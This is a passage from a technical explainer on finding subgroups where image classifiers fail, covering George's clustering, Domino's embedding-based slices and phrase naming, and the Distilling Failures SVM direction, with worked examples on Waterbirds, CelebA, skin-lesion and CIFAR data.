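| Land-birds on water (Waterbirds) | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| The digit 8 (handwritten digits) | 0.012 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The clusters exceeded the precision and recall figures in 80% of runs for the digit 8 and in every run for the others. All the figures are for the training data.

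George's high recall and low precision mean that it gathered nearly the whole subclass but mixed it with many other examples. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 56 water-birds on land and 1,057 on water in the Waterbirds training set. With a recall of 0.91, the cluster contains about 51 of the 56. With a precision of 0.19, it also contains roughly 217 water-birds on water. The cluster covers about a quarter of the class, so a random selection of the same size would have caught only about 13 of the 56.

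For CelebA, the same calculation gives a cluster of about 8,700 blond people, of whom 1,220 are men. A random sample of 20 photos from the cluster would include about three men, compared with one in a random sample of 20 from all the photos of blond people. That difference is easy to overlook, so a person who doesn't already suspect that gender matters might not work out what is wrong, even though George has narrowed the search considerably.

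Precision also depends on how common the subclass is in the data. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 water-birds on each background. If the cluster included the same share of each group there as in training, it would hold about 121 water-birds on land and 27 on water, and its precision would rise from 19% to about 82%. A developer who can collect validation data with more variety than the training data may therefore get much more interpretable clusters without changing the algorithm.

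### Estimates of worst-group accuracy

A cluster can be useful even if nobody can name it. Its accuracy gives the developer an estimate of how badly the classifier does on its worst subclass. Sohoni and colleagues compared the accuracy of the worst cluster with the accuracy on the worst true subclass, for classifiers with standard training:

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst true subclass |
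|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

On Waterbirds, the worst cluster shows 20.5 points of a 34-point gap, so a developer would see a serious problem but still overestimate accuracy on the worst subclass by 13.5 points. On the digits, the estimated accuracy was too low, which Sohoni and colleagues attribute to the cluster of crossed 7s. The known subclasses were the ten digits, so the "true" worst-subclass accuracy did not count crossed 7s separately.

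Low precision is one reason for the optimistic estimates, because the other examples in a cluster dilute the failing ones. But dilution alone would have hidden more of the gap. Suppose the worst Waterbirds cluster is the one with the water-birds on land, with the same 19% share in the test data. Then the accuracy $a$ on the rest of the cluster follows from

$$0.19 \times 63.3\% + 0.81 \times a = 76.8\%$$

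which gives about 80%, far below the overall 97.3%. The cluster seems to have collected difficult water-birds of both kinds, as one would expect from a grouping based on the loss component. Its accuracy is a useful warning, but it is not a measurement of one clean subclass. When Sohoni and colleagues used clusters of BiT features for CelebA instead, the worst cluster had an accuracy of 33.9%, which is closer to the true 40.3% but errs on the pessimistic side.

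In theory, a developer could avoid assigning each example to a single cluster. Sohoni and colleagues show that a weighted average over the whole class gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on subclass $c$, if each example has the weight

$$w(x,c) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{subclass } c)}{p(x \mid \text{class})}$$

An image that is three times as likely in the subclass as in the class overall gets a weight of three. Computing these weights requires the true probability distributions, which nobody has for photographs. In preliminary experiments that used estimated probabilities, retraining with these weights worked less well than retraining on ordinary clusters, so George uses the clusters.

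### The skin-lesion case

The clearest practical finding comes from ISIC, the skin-lesion dataset, where the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. George separated the benign images with a coloured patch from the other benign images. All the benign images with a patch came from SONIC, a study of moles in children.

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues independently examined the same patches, which they describe as colour calibration charts, in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021). They found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones, so a classifier can call every image with a patch benign and be right about all of those images in this dataset.

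In the runs where George also separated the benign lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, one cluster contained at least 92% of the images of these lesions. These images made up at least 77% of that cluster and under 7% of each of the others. Sohoni and colleagues recognised this pattern after inspecting the images and checking the records of how doctors had confirmed each diagnosis.

With standard training, the network has an AUC of 0.875 on these images, so it scores a random biopsied benign lesion as more suspicious than a random cancer about one time in eight. For benign lesions overall, the AUC is 0.957, and this happens about one time in 23.

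To use such a network, a developer chooses a threshold and treats every lesion that scores above it as suspicious. Sohoni and colleagues warn that a single threshold based on the overall results would miss more cancers than intended among the difficult cases. The way this happens depends on how the developer sets the threshold. The patch and biopsy clusters contain only benign images, so removing one of them from the test cannot change how many cancers a fixed threshold catches. When Nauta and colleagues left out the images with patches, for example, their classifier still detected 90.2% of cancers, but the share of benign lesions it correctly cleared fell from 75.0% to 53.7%.

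Setting the threshold by the number of false alarms can endanger patients. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 benign images, half of them with patches, and the developer accepts 100 false alarms. Images with patches cause almost none, so nearly all 100 come from the other 500 images, a rate of 20%. A clinic whose photos have no patches would then see twice the planned rate of 10%. If its staff raised the threshold to bring the rate back down to 10%, the network would miss more cancers than expected from the validation results. The trade-off would be even worse for lesions as ambiguous as those in the biopsy cluster. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that the right threshold differs from cluster to cluster.

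A patch next to a real cancer is a more direct danger. Nauta and colleagues digitally inserted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions, and the share their classifier detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. The learned association between patches and benign lesions explains only part of that fall. Detection also fell, from 83.9% to 51.2%, for a second classifier trained on images with the patches digitally removed. An unfamiliar bright object may confuse even a classifier that has learned nothing about patches.

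They also replaced the patches in benign images with artificial skin. Their original classifier then correctly classified 78.8% of these images, down from 99.9% with the patches, but still far above its 53.7% on benign images that never had a patch. The lesions photographed with patches were probably easier to recognise as benign even without them, so the patch explains only part of the difference between George's clusters.

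## How does Domino find error slices and describe them in words?

George finds clusters but leaves people to work out what each one contains. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino to suggest a description as well. It has three steps:

1. Embed each validation example with a network that places inputs and text in the same space.
2. Slice the examples into groups, using a statistical model of their embeddings, class labels and predictions.
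3. Describe each group with the best-fitting phrase from a prepared list.

### How training aligns inputs with text

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. At each step, they took a batch of $N$ images with their accompanying texts and compared every image with every text. Training makes the embeddings more similar for the $N$ real pairs and less similar for the $N^2-N$ wrong ones.

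The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If $s_{ik}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and text $k$, the loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct text. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect it. Suppose a batch has only two pairs, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to the other. With $\tau = 0.07$, CLIP's starting value, the correct caption gets a probability of 81%. A second loss does the same for each text, comparing it with the images, and training minimises the average of the two losses. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick out each image's text from 32,767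 wrong ones.

To do this well, the image network has to preserve the details that captions mention, such as eyeglasses or racing stripes. People describe slices in similar terms, so Eyuboglu and colleagues expected these embeddings to produce coherent groups. The network may lose details that captions rarely mention. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore assume that the training text covers features a classifier might wrongly rely on, including object attributes and patient demographics.

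CLIP is a simplified version of ConVIRT, a method for medical images that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (2020). ConVIRT matches a randomly cropped X-ray with a random sentence from the radiologist's report. X-rays of different conditions look much alike, and similar training on images alone had given little benefit.

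Domino uses a different embedding for each kind of data:

| Input | Embedding | Paired text | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | CLIP | Text from the web | 400 million |
| Chest X-rays | ConVIRT and MIMIC-CLIP | Radiologists' reports | 89,651 |
| Brain-wave recordings (EEG) | EEG-CLIP | Neurologists' reports | 6,254 |

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained MIMIC-CLIP with batches of 64 and EEG-CLIP with batches of 32, so each training step compared the correct pairings with far fewer wrong ones than in CLIP's training. For EEG-CLIP, they also gave a tenth of the weight in the loss to seizure detection, which was the task of the classifiers they wanted to examine.

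### The mixture model

For each validation example $i$, Domino has an embedding $z_i$, a class label $y_i$ and a prediction $\hat{y}_i$. It assumes that the data came about as follows:

1. Each example belongs to one of $K$ slices, and slice $j$ has a probability, or weight, of $w_j$.
2. The embeddings in slice $j$ follow a Gaussian distribution with centre $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$, which describes their spread.
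3. The class labels in the slice follow a categorical distribution $p_j$, which is a list of probabilities, one for each class.
4. The classifier's predictions in the slice follow another categorical distribution, $\hat{p}_j$.

Within a slice, the model treats the embedding, label and prediction as independent of one another. The log-likelihood measures how well a set of slices accounts for the whole validation set:

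$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j \; \mathcal{N}(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\; p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\; \hat{p}_j(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density, which is high when an embedding lies near the slice's centre. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the labels and predictions count. At $\gamma=0$ they have no effect, and the model is an ordinary Gaussian mixture that groups examples by the similarity of their embeddings alone.

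The independence assumption pushes Domino towards slices with one label and one kind of prediction, even though a good classifier's predictions depend heavily on the correct label. In a slice that is half cars and half other objects, all classified correctly, the label and the prediction each have a probability of 0.5, so together they contribute a factor of $0.25^\gamma$ for every example. Splitting the cars and the other objects into two slices of half the weight raises this factor to 1. Even with the halved weight, the product of the weight and the factor doubles at $\gamma=1$ and grows about 524,000 times at $\gamma=10$.

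The same pressure separates missed cars (false negatives) from other objects that the classifier mistakes for cars (false positives). A method that uses only the size of the loss cannot tell them apart, because a car with a predicted car probability of 0.1 and a tree with one of 0.9 have the same loss. Eyuboglu and colleagues make this criticism of Spotlight, an earlier algorithm that searches an embedding for regions of high loss and that inspired Domino's model.

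Domino makes two simplifications to speed up fitting. When an embedding has more than about 256 numbers, Domino first compresses it to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It also ignores correlations between these numbers, so each slice needs only 128 variances instead of the 8,256 values in a full covariance matrix.

### Fitting the slices

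Domino has to estimate both what the slices look like and which examples belong to them, since neither is given. It estimates the two jointly using expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between assigning examples to slices and re-estimating the slices.

The assignment is soft, meaning that an example can belong partly to several slices. Its share in slice $j$ is that slice's term in the likelihood, divided by the total over all slices:

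$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_j\,\mathcal{N}(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\,\hat{p}_j(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} w_l\,\mathcal{N}(z_i;\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,p_l(y_i)^{\gamma}\,\hat{p}_l(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma}}$$

Domino then re-estimates each slice from these shares. The new weight is the average share, and the new centre is an average of the embeddings weighted by their shares:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_{ij}, \qquad \mu_j = \frac{\sum_i q_{ij}\, z_i}{\sum_i q_{ij}}$$

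The variances and the two lists of class probabilities are weighted averages too, so an example with a share of 0.64 in a slice counts as 0.64 of an example there. The Domino source code uses $\gamma$ only in the assignment step. Leaving it out of the re-estimation doesn't change the result, because multiplying a log probability by a constant does not move its maximum. The two steps repeat until the likelihood stops improving noticeably or the algorithm reaches a set number of rounds, 100 by default.

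The result can depend on the starting point. Gaussian mixtures often start from clusters of similar embeddings, but Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this produced slices that mixed errors with correct predictions. Domino instead starts from the confusion matrix, the table that counts each combination of class label and prediction. A car detector has four combinations: recognised cars, missed cars, false alarms and correctly rejected objects. With 25 slices, each combination gets at least six, and each example starts out divided almost equally among the slices for its own combination. Random noise makes those slices slightly different so they can diverge during fitting.

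With this start, the software requires at least one slice for each combination of label and prediction, so the number of slices grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes need 100 slices, and the usual 25 are enough for five classes at most.

### How gamma trades coherence for errors

Suppose a car detector has two slices that contain only cars. Slice A holds ordinary cars and has a weight of 0.9, and slice B holds racecars and has a weight of 0.1. The chance that the classifier predicts "not car" is 0.05 in A and 0.8 in B. Now take a missed car whose embedding lies equally close to both slices. The Gaussian terms cancel, as do the label terms, so the car's share in B is

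$$q_B = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8^{\gamma}}{0.1 \times 0.8^{\gamma} + 0.9 \times 0.05^{\gamma}}$$

| $\gamma$ | Share in A | Share in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

At $\gamma=0$ the car goes mostly to A because A is nine times as large. A miss is 16 times as likely in B, and at $\gamma=1$ this outweighs the difference in size. At $\gamma=10$ the factor of 16 becomes $16^{10}$, about a trillion.

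A value as high as 10 makes sense because the embedding has 128 numbers, and small differences in each of them add up. Suppose the two slices have the same spread, and distances from their centres are measured in standard deviations. At $\gamma=1$, the missed car would go mostly to A if its squared distance from A were smaller than that from the other slice by an average of 0.009 per number. At $\gamma=10$, the difference would have to be about 0.4 per number. With a low $\gamma$, the embedding can easily outweigh the error, much as it did when Eyuboglu and colleagues appended the loss as one extra number.

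A high $\gamma$ can place a missed car in B even if it looks noticeably more like the ordinary cars in A. With enough such cars, B is no longer a slice of racecars. Racecars that the classifier gets right also tend to drop out of B. A correctly recognised car that lies equally close to both slices has a share in B of 0.02 at $\gamma=1$ and practically zero at $\gamma=10$. The error rate inside B can therefore be much higher than the classifier's error rate on racecars in general.

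Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma=10$ in their experiments. They advise lowering it when the slices seem incoherent and raising it when the classifier does not do badly on them. Bissoto and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they varied the weight of the predictions in tests on X-rays and skin lesions. In their tutorial, Eyuboglu and colleagues used 40 for a car detector and 20 for a necktie detector. Domino's *Slice* documentation allows separate values for labels and predictions, and gives a default of 1. A developer who keeps the default will get slices that depend much less on errors than those in the published experiments.

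The software can also use the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its final answers, so that a less confident mistake counts for less than a more confident one. If the classifier had given the missed car a 30% probability of being a car, the car's share in B at $\gamma=1$ would be 0.18 instead of 0.64.

### Choosing which slices to report

The mixture model covers the whole validation set, so many of its slices contain mostly correct predictions. Domino therefore fits more slices than it needs and reports those with the largest difference between the predictions and the labels:

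$$\sum_{c} \left| \hat{p}_j(c) - p_j(c) \right|$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. In the example above, slice A scores 0.1 and slice B scores 1.6. The software reports five slices by default.

This score differs from an error rate because it can be zero even when every prediction in a slice is wrong. This would happen if the slice held only missed cars and false alarms, in equal numbers, since half its labels and half its predictions would then be "car". Domino's initialization from the confusion matrix and its preference for one kind of error per slice make such a mixture unlikely, but they do not rule it out.

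Eyuboglu and colleagues tried the procedure on the car classifier whose 155 errors they had struggled to sort by hand. One slice contained 15 images, mostly cars that the classifier had missed or recognised with low confidence. Domino's phrases suggested photos taken from inside a car, and the images matched that description. Four other slices showed off-road driving, vintage trucks, racecars and police vehicles, and a sixth had no apparent theme.

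How much these slices matter depends on what the classifier is for. In Stanford AI Lab's example, a sports broadcaster would care a lot about missed racecars, while a company building self-driving cars might not mind missing photos of car interiors.

### How Domino names a slice

Domino does not write its descriptions. It embeds every phrase on a prepared list and looks for the one that best matches the slice:

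1. Average the embeddings of the examples in the slice, weighted by their shares.
2. Find the most common class label in the slice, and average the embeddings of all validation examples with that label.
3. Subtract the class average from the slice average.
4. Compute the dot product of the result with each phrase's embedding, and return the phrase with the highest value.

In symbols, with $\bar{z}_{\text{slice}}$ and $\bar{z}_{\text{class}}$ for the two averages and $g(t)$ for the embedding of phrase $t$, Domino returns

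$$\arg\max_t \; g(t) \cdot (\bar{z}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}})$$

The dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way.

The subtraction stops Domino from just naming the class. In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, the first for how car-like an image is and the second for how strongly it suggests racing. The average embedding is (0.9, 0.4) for a slice of racecars and (0.9, 0.1) for all cars. The phrase "car" has the embedding (1, 0), and "racecar" has (0.6, 0.8).

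| Phrase | Score without subtraction | Score with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| "car" | 0.90 | 0 |
| "racecar" | 0.86 | 0.24 |

The subtraction leaves only the difference between the slice and its class, so the highest-ranked word is "racecar" instead of "car", which would give the developer no useful information.

The classifier's errors affect a slice's description only by influencing which examples are in the slice, so the description may not identify what caused the errors.

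The source of the phrases depends on the data. For the celebrity photos in CelebA, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote 30 templates, such as "a photo of a man" with a blank for an adjective. They used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to generate 100,000 phrases from the templates, and kept the 10,000 most plausible according to BERT. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, they put each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For medical data, they used doctors' reports, 159,830 for X-rays and 41,258 for EEG recordings. Domino then returns an existing report that resembles the slice, and the developer has to work out which part is relevant. In three tests with seizure detectors that did badly on young patients, Domino returned reports that mentioned young age.

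### How often the name is right

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured the quality of the names on photographs, in a benchmark of classifiers with known error slices. They checked where the slice's true name, or a synonym from the dictionary database WordNet, appeared in Domino's ranking of thousands of phrases:

| Cause of the error slice | Correct name first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
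| Rare subgroup | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Misleading correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Mislabelled subgroup | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Domino's top phrase was right far more often than a random choice from 10,000 phrases would be, but it was still wrong in about six cases out of ten. In roughly half the cases, none of the top ten phrases was right. Reading all ten gives the developer a better chance of seeing the correct name, especially for rare subgroups, but the developer must then decide which one to believe. The benchmark's slices also came from existing labels with short names, and a weakness in a real classifier may be harder to describe in a word or two.

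Domino did less well in an independent test. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, ran it on two image classifiers, ViT-H/14 and the weaker ResNet-50, and generated five descriptions for each of six kinds of object. When the phrases came from BERT, 61.6% of the descriptions were nonsense or did not mention the object. One was "a photo of setup by banana". When they replaced BERT's phrases with ones from OFA, an image-captioning network, the share fell to 33.3%.

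They then collected new web images that matched the remaining descriptions and measured how often the classifiers failed. For comparison, they did the same with plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana", and with descriptions that people had developed using AdaVision. A person using this tool proposes a description, sees how the classifier performs on matching images, and refines the description.

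| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 failures | ResNet-50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the object only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with BERT phrases | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with OFA captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| People using AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues describe Domino's rates as close to the baselines. They also compare them with failure rates on the original ImageNet photos, 11.5% and 23.7%, but those figures use a looser definition of failure. The plain descriptions are a fairer baseline because they use the same image source and definition. Compared with them, Domino's descriptions led to harder images, with about six times as many failures for ViT-H/14, but people found much more serious weaknesses. Both classifiers were stronger than those in earlier tests of slice discovery, which left Domino fewer errors to learn from.

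Some descriptions fitted their slices but did not identify the cause of the errors. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched the description "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

### Limits of the phrase list and the embedding

Domino can only return phrases from its list. The ImageNet list has single words, so Domino could suggest "interior" but not "a car's dashboard seen from the back seat". A longer list helps only if someone anticipates the right kind of phrase. *HiBug2* avoids a fixed list by generating visual attributes for each task.

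Longer phrases also require the embedding to capture finer distinctions. Radford and colleagues had CLIP choose the best of at least six captions for each of 515 surveillance images, and it was right 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly correct, such as one with the wrong colour of car, accuracy fell to 51.1%. CLIP did little better than guessing on small details, such as whether a person was standing in the corner. Domino ranks phrases using the same kind of comparison, so it may return a phrase that is nearly correct but wrong in an important detail.

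The embedding can also attach a prejudiced description to a slice of people. Radford and colleagues had CLIP label 10,000 photos of faces, using a list of labels that included animals and crime-related terms. It gave an animal label to about 14% of the photos of Black people, but to under 8% for every other racial group. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the photos of men and 9.8% of the photos of women. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reviews later work on CLIP and reports near-universal agreement that such biases come from stereotypes in the training data.

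In the same experiment, when Radford and colleagues added "child" to the list of labels, the share of three- to nine-year-olds given an animal or crime-related label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. Similarly, if Domino's phrase list lacks the right description of a group of people, an offensive or misleading phrase may rank first.

### Choosing the number of slices

The developer must also decide how many slices to fit. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 25 in their main experiments, 30 for the necktie detector and 60 for the car detector. The confusion-matrix start set aside half of the 60 for errors, so each of these slices had about five of the 155 errors. With many more slices, each would have had too few errors to show a pattern.

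Later methods try to make this choice less arbitrary. *CASPER* (2026) describes one by Olesen and colleagues that also uses Gaussian mixtures, but clusters positive and negative examples separately and sets the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion. This score improves as the mixture fits the data better and worsens with each extra parameter. A good score does not guarantee that a person will recognise what the clusters contain.

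Konforti and colleagues still set the number of slices by tuning, but they rank the results so that a developer can look at the most informative ones first. Their method, CB-SLICE, ranks a slice highly if the classifier makes the same wrong prediction throughout and the examples lie close together, and it ranks very small slices lower. Ranking makes fitting too many slices less of a problem, but it cannot separate two patterns that the method has already merged into one slice.

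## How does Distilling Failures turn errors into a direction?

Domino sorts a validation set into many slices and then picks out those with unusual errors. Distilling Failures instead predicts when the classifier will be wrong by fitting one flat boundary per class in CLIP's embedding space, with most of the correct predictions on one side and most of the mistakes on the other. The failure direction runs at right angles to this boundary, so images along it range from easier to harder for the classifier. *TRoVe* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2025) calls the method Distilling Failures, while some other papers call it Failure Directions.

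### Fitting the boundary

Jain and colleagues find the boundary with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that separates two sets of points with a flat surface and leaves as wide a gap between them as it can. They repeat these steps for each class:

1. Embed the validation images of that class with CLIP.
2. Put all the numbers in the embeddings on a common scale, then stretch or shrink each embedding to a length of 1.
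3. Mark each image +1 if the original classifier got it right and −1 if it got it wrong.
4. Train the SVM to predict these marks from the embeddings.

Training looks for a list of weights $w$ and an intercept $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1-c_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr)$$

where $x_i$ is an image's embedding and $c_i$ is its mark. The first term favours a wide gap, because smaller weights correspond to a wider one. The second adds a penalty for every image that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $C$ sets how much these penalties count. Mistakes are usually the smaller set, so the SVM gives each one extra weight to stop the correct predictions from dominating.

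The trained SVM gives any image of the class a decision value:

$$h(x) = w\cdot x + b$$

The SVM predicts that the classifier will be right when the value is positive and wrong when it is negative. The value is proportional to the image's distance from the boundary, so it ranks images from hardest (most negative) to easiest. The weights $w$ form the direction, which points towards the easier images.

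In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. Suppose a classifier often mistakes old women for young people, and the SVM for the class "old" has $w = (0, -1)$ and $b = 0$. An old man at (0.8, −0.6) then has a decision value of 0.6, and an old woman at (0.8, 0.6) has −0.6. The SVM flags the woman's photo as a likely mistake even if the classifier got it right.

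A flat boundary is a deliberately simple choice. It can predict mistakes well only if many of them differ from the correct predictions in the same way, so it tends to miss errors whose causes are specific to one image. The classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the correct class, is less selective because it drops when an image is difficult for any reason.

### Measuring the strength of the pattern

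CLIP embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, so even a flat boundary can separate a few hundred images partly by chance. Jain and colleagues therefore use cross-validation. They split the validation images in two, train the SVM on one half, test it on the other, and then swap the halves. The score is the balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl(P(h<0 \mid \text{mistake}) + P(h>0 \mid \text{correct})\Bigr)$$

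Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of the classifier's mistakes that the SVM identifies and the share of the classifier's correct predictions that it identifies. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. If the classifier is right about 79% of images, an SVM that always predicts "right" is 79% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

A higher SVM score means that the classifier's mistakes follow a more consistent pattern. Distilling Failures tested this by training classifiers to label celebrity faces as old or young, using training sets in which gender was increasingly tied to age. The most balanced set had equal numbers of old and young people within each gender. In the least balanced, the common combinations of age and gender outnumbered the rare ones by eight to one. The SVM's score rose with the imbalance.

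Distilling Failures runs a similar test on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100. Removing more of one subclass per broad class from the training data raised the SVM's score and lowered the classifier's accuracy on the depleted subclasses. When the share removed was the same for every broad class, the classes with higher scores also tended to have more of their mistakes in the depleted subclass.

A developer with a thousand classes could use the score to decide which ones to examine first. The score is slightly too high, because the same cross-validation is used to choose the best value of $C$. A high score shows only that something in the embedding predicts the mistakes, which a person may not be able to recognise.

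### Describing the direction in words

CLIP places text in the same space as images, so the SVM can score a caption too. The method starts with a generic reference caption that fits the whole class, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific candidates. If $r$ is the embedding of the reference and $c$ that of a candidate, the score is

$$h(d_c) = w\cdot d_c + b, \qquad d_c = \frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

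Subtracting $r$ leaves only what the candidate adds to the reference, and dividing by the length keeps only the direction of that difference. The candidate with the most negative score describes the hard images, and the one with the most positive score describes the easy ones. The intercept $b$ is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their order.

In the two-number example, let the reference "a photo of a person" be (1, 0) and the candidate "a photo of a woman" be (0.8, 0.6). The calculation, leaving out the intercept, is

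$$c-r = (-0.2,\; 0.6), \qquad \lVert c-r\rVert = \sqrt{0.04+0.36} \approx 0.632$$

$$d_c \approx (-0.316,\; 0.949), \qquad (0,-1)\cdot d_c \approx -0.95$$

The lowest possible score here is −1, so the caption clearly marks a hard case.

Because of the division, the score depends on the direction in which a caption differs from the reference, not on how much it differs. A minor detail that is associated with the real pattern can therefore rank first. Suppose "a photo of a person wearing earrings" is at (0.96, 0.28), much closer to the reference than "a photo of a woman" is. Its score is −0.99, which is slightly more extreme than the score for "a photo of a woman".

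Domino, by contrast, compares phrases with the average of a slice, after subtracting the average of its class. Distilling Failures treats such an average as a proxy and captions the direction itself. The difference matters when the hard images share a feature that doesn't make them hard. Suppose most of the photos of old women were taken on a red carpet, but among people of the same gender, the classifier does no worse on red-carpet photos than on others. The average of a slice of old women would still reflect the carpet, and Domino might mention it. An SVM would probably give the carpet little weight, because gender predicts the mistakes better. If every woman stood on a red carpet and no man did, neither method could show which feature mattered.

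Like Domino, Distilling Failures can only choose from captions that someone has prepared. The captions also have to suit the class, because the SVM was trained only on images of that class and its scores for unrelated text may be meaningless. The team sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 37 broader categories and wrote suitable phrases for them, such as "in a tank" for fish. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, object that this requires human involvement for each new dataset, which is why they compared the captions with those of their own method on only two datasets.

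### Drawing the direction

An image generator can show the failure direction without any list of captions. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing random noise, and some of them take a CLIP embedding as a guide to what the image should contain. Jain and colleagues start from the reference caption's embedding $r$ and rotate it part of the way towards the hard or easy end of the direction:

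$$z = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,r + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v$$

Here $v$ is $-w$ for harder images and $w$ for easier ones, with $w$ scaled to a length of 1. The angle between $r$ and $v$ is $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that angle to turn $r$ towards $v$. Distilling Failures usually sets $\alpha$ to 0.1. In the two-number example, the full angle is 90 degrees, so $r$ turns 9 degrees towards the hard end, from (1, 0) to about (0.99, 0.16). Most of the reference remains, so the generated image should still show a person.

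The SVM and the generator have to use the same version of CLIP, so Distilling Failures trained new SVMs on the embeddings that its generator used. In a test on CIFAR-10, the cat images generated at the hard end of the direction showed white cats on grass, which matched the description that the caption score had selected. The team then generated 100 images per class at each setting and ran the original classifier on them. It did worst on the images from the hard end and best on those from the easy end.

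This is good evidence that the direction affects the classifier, at least on generated images. A person still has to look at the pictures and work out what they have in common.

### Faces with a planted correlation

Jain and colleagues ran their main test on the CelebA age classifier from their comparison of embeddings. Its training set had relatively few old women and young men. These two groups made up 33% of the test set but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as likely mistakes.

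That share is even higher than the rare combinations' share of the classifier's actual mistakes, which must have been about 70%, given its accuracy on each combination. The flat boundary captured gender and missed many of the errors unrelated to it.

The SVM also placed more people of the rarer gender among the hardest test images than the classifier's confidence or Domino did. The comparison used only two Domino slices, though, so it doesn't show how Domino would have done with its usual 25.

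Both methods' captions pointed to gender. For young people, the SVM's top captions described men, for example "a photo of a man who has no beard". Domino's phrases for its two slices included "a photo of tina turner" and "a photo of a satisfied man". Jain and colleagues consider Domino's phrases too specific to convey the general trend, but their own list of about 300 captions was much better suited to the task. It combined "old" and "young" with "person", "man" and "woman" and with facial features from CelebA's annotations. Domino's phrases came from a general set written by a language model.

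For the class "old", the SVM's top three captions all described a young woman, in one case "who has heavy makeup on". These captions can't be literally right, since everyone in the class is labeled "old". The direction probably combines gender with a youthful appearance, which would also lead the classifier to predict "young". A developer should therefore read such a caption as a clue to what makes images hard to classify, not as the name of an actual group.

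#### The balanced validation set

The validation set in the main test had 1,795 images of each combination of age and gender. To build such a set, a developer has to know that gender matters and have labels for it, information that a slice discovery method should not need.

Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a validation set as skewed as the training data, with 810 images of each rare combination and 3,240 of each common one. The SVMs still picked up gender, and were still more reliable than the classifier's confidence for finding the rare combinations.

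A rough calculation helps explain why. Assume that the classifier is as accurate on the validation images of old people as on the test images, 54.2% for women and 90.4% for men. Now take a rule that predicts a mistake for every woman and a correct answer for every man:

| Validation set | Women's share of the mistakes | Men's share of the correct predictions | Balanced accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
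| Balanced | 83% | 63% | 73% |
| Skewed | 54% | 87% | 71% |

Gender predicts mistakes almost equally well in both sets. The skewed set makes the task harder mainly because it has fewer old women to learn from, with about 370 misclassified instead of about 820. This shortage could matter more with a much smaller validation set or a much rarer subgroup.

In a more realistic test, Distilling Failures used CelebA with its original mix of people. Women made up 39.5% of the old people but 55.0% of the classifier's mistakes on old people. Men made up 31.6% of the young people but 57.1% of the mistakes on young people. The SVMs, trained on the standard validation set, again identified this pattern more reliably than confidence did.

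### Rare subclasses

A misleading correlation, such as the one between age and gender, affects many images in the same way, which suits a linear rule. Jain and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to test whether the method also works when a subgroup is rare. In each broad class, they removed 75% of the training images of one subclass, such as beavers in "aquatic mammals". The SVMs placed the rare subclass among the hardest images more consistently than the classifier's confidence did.

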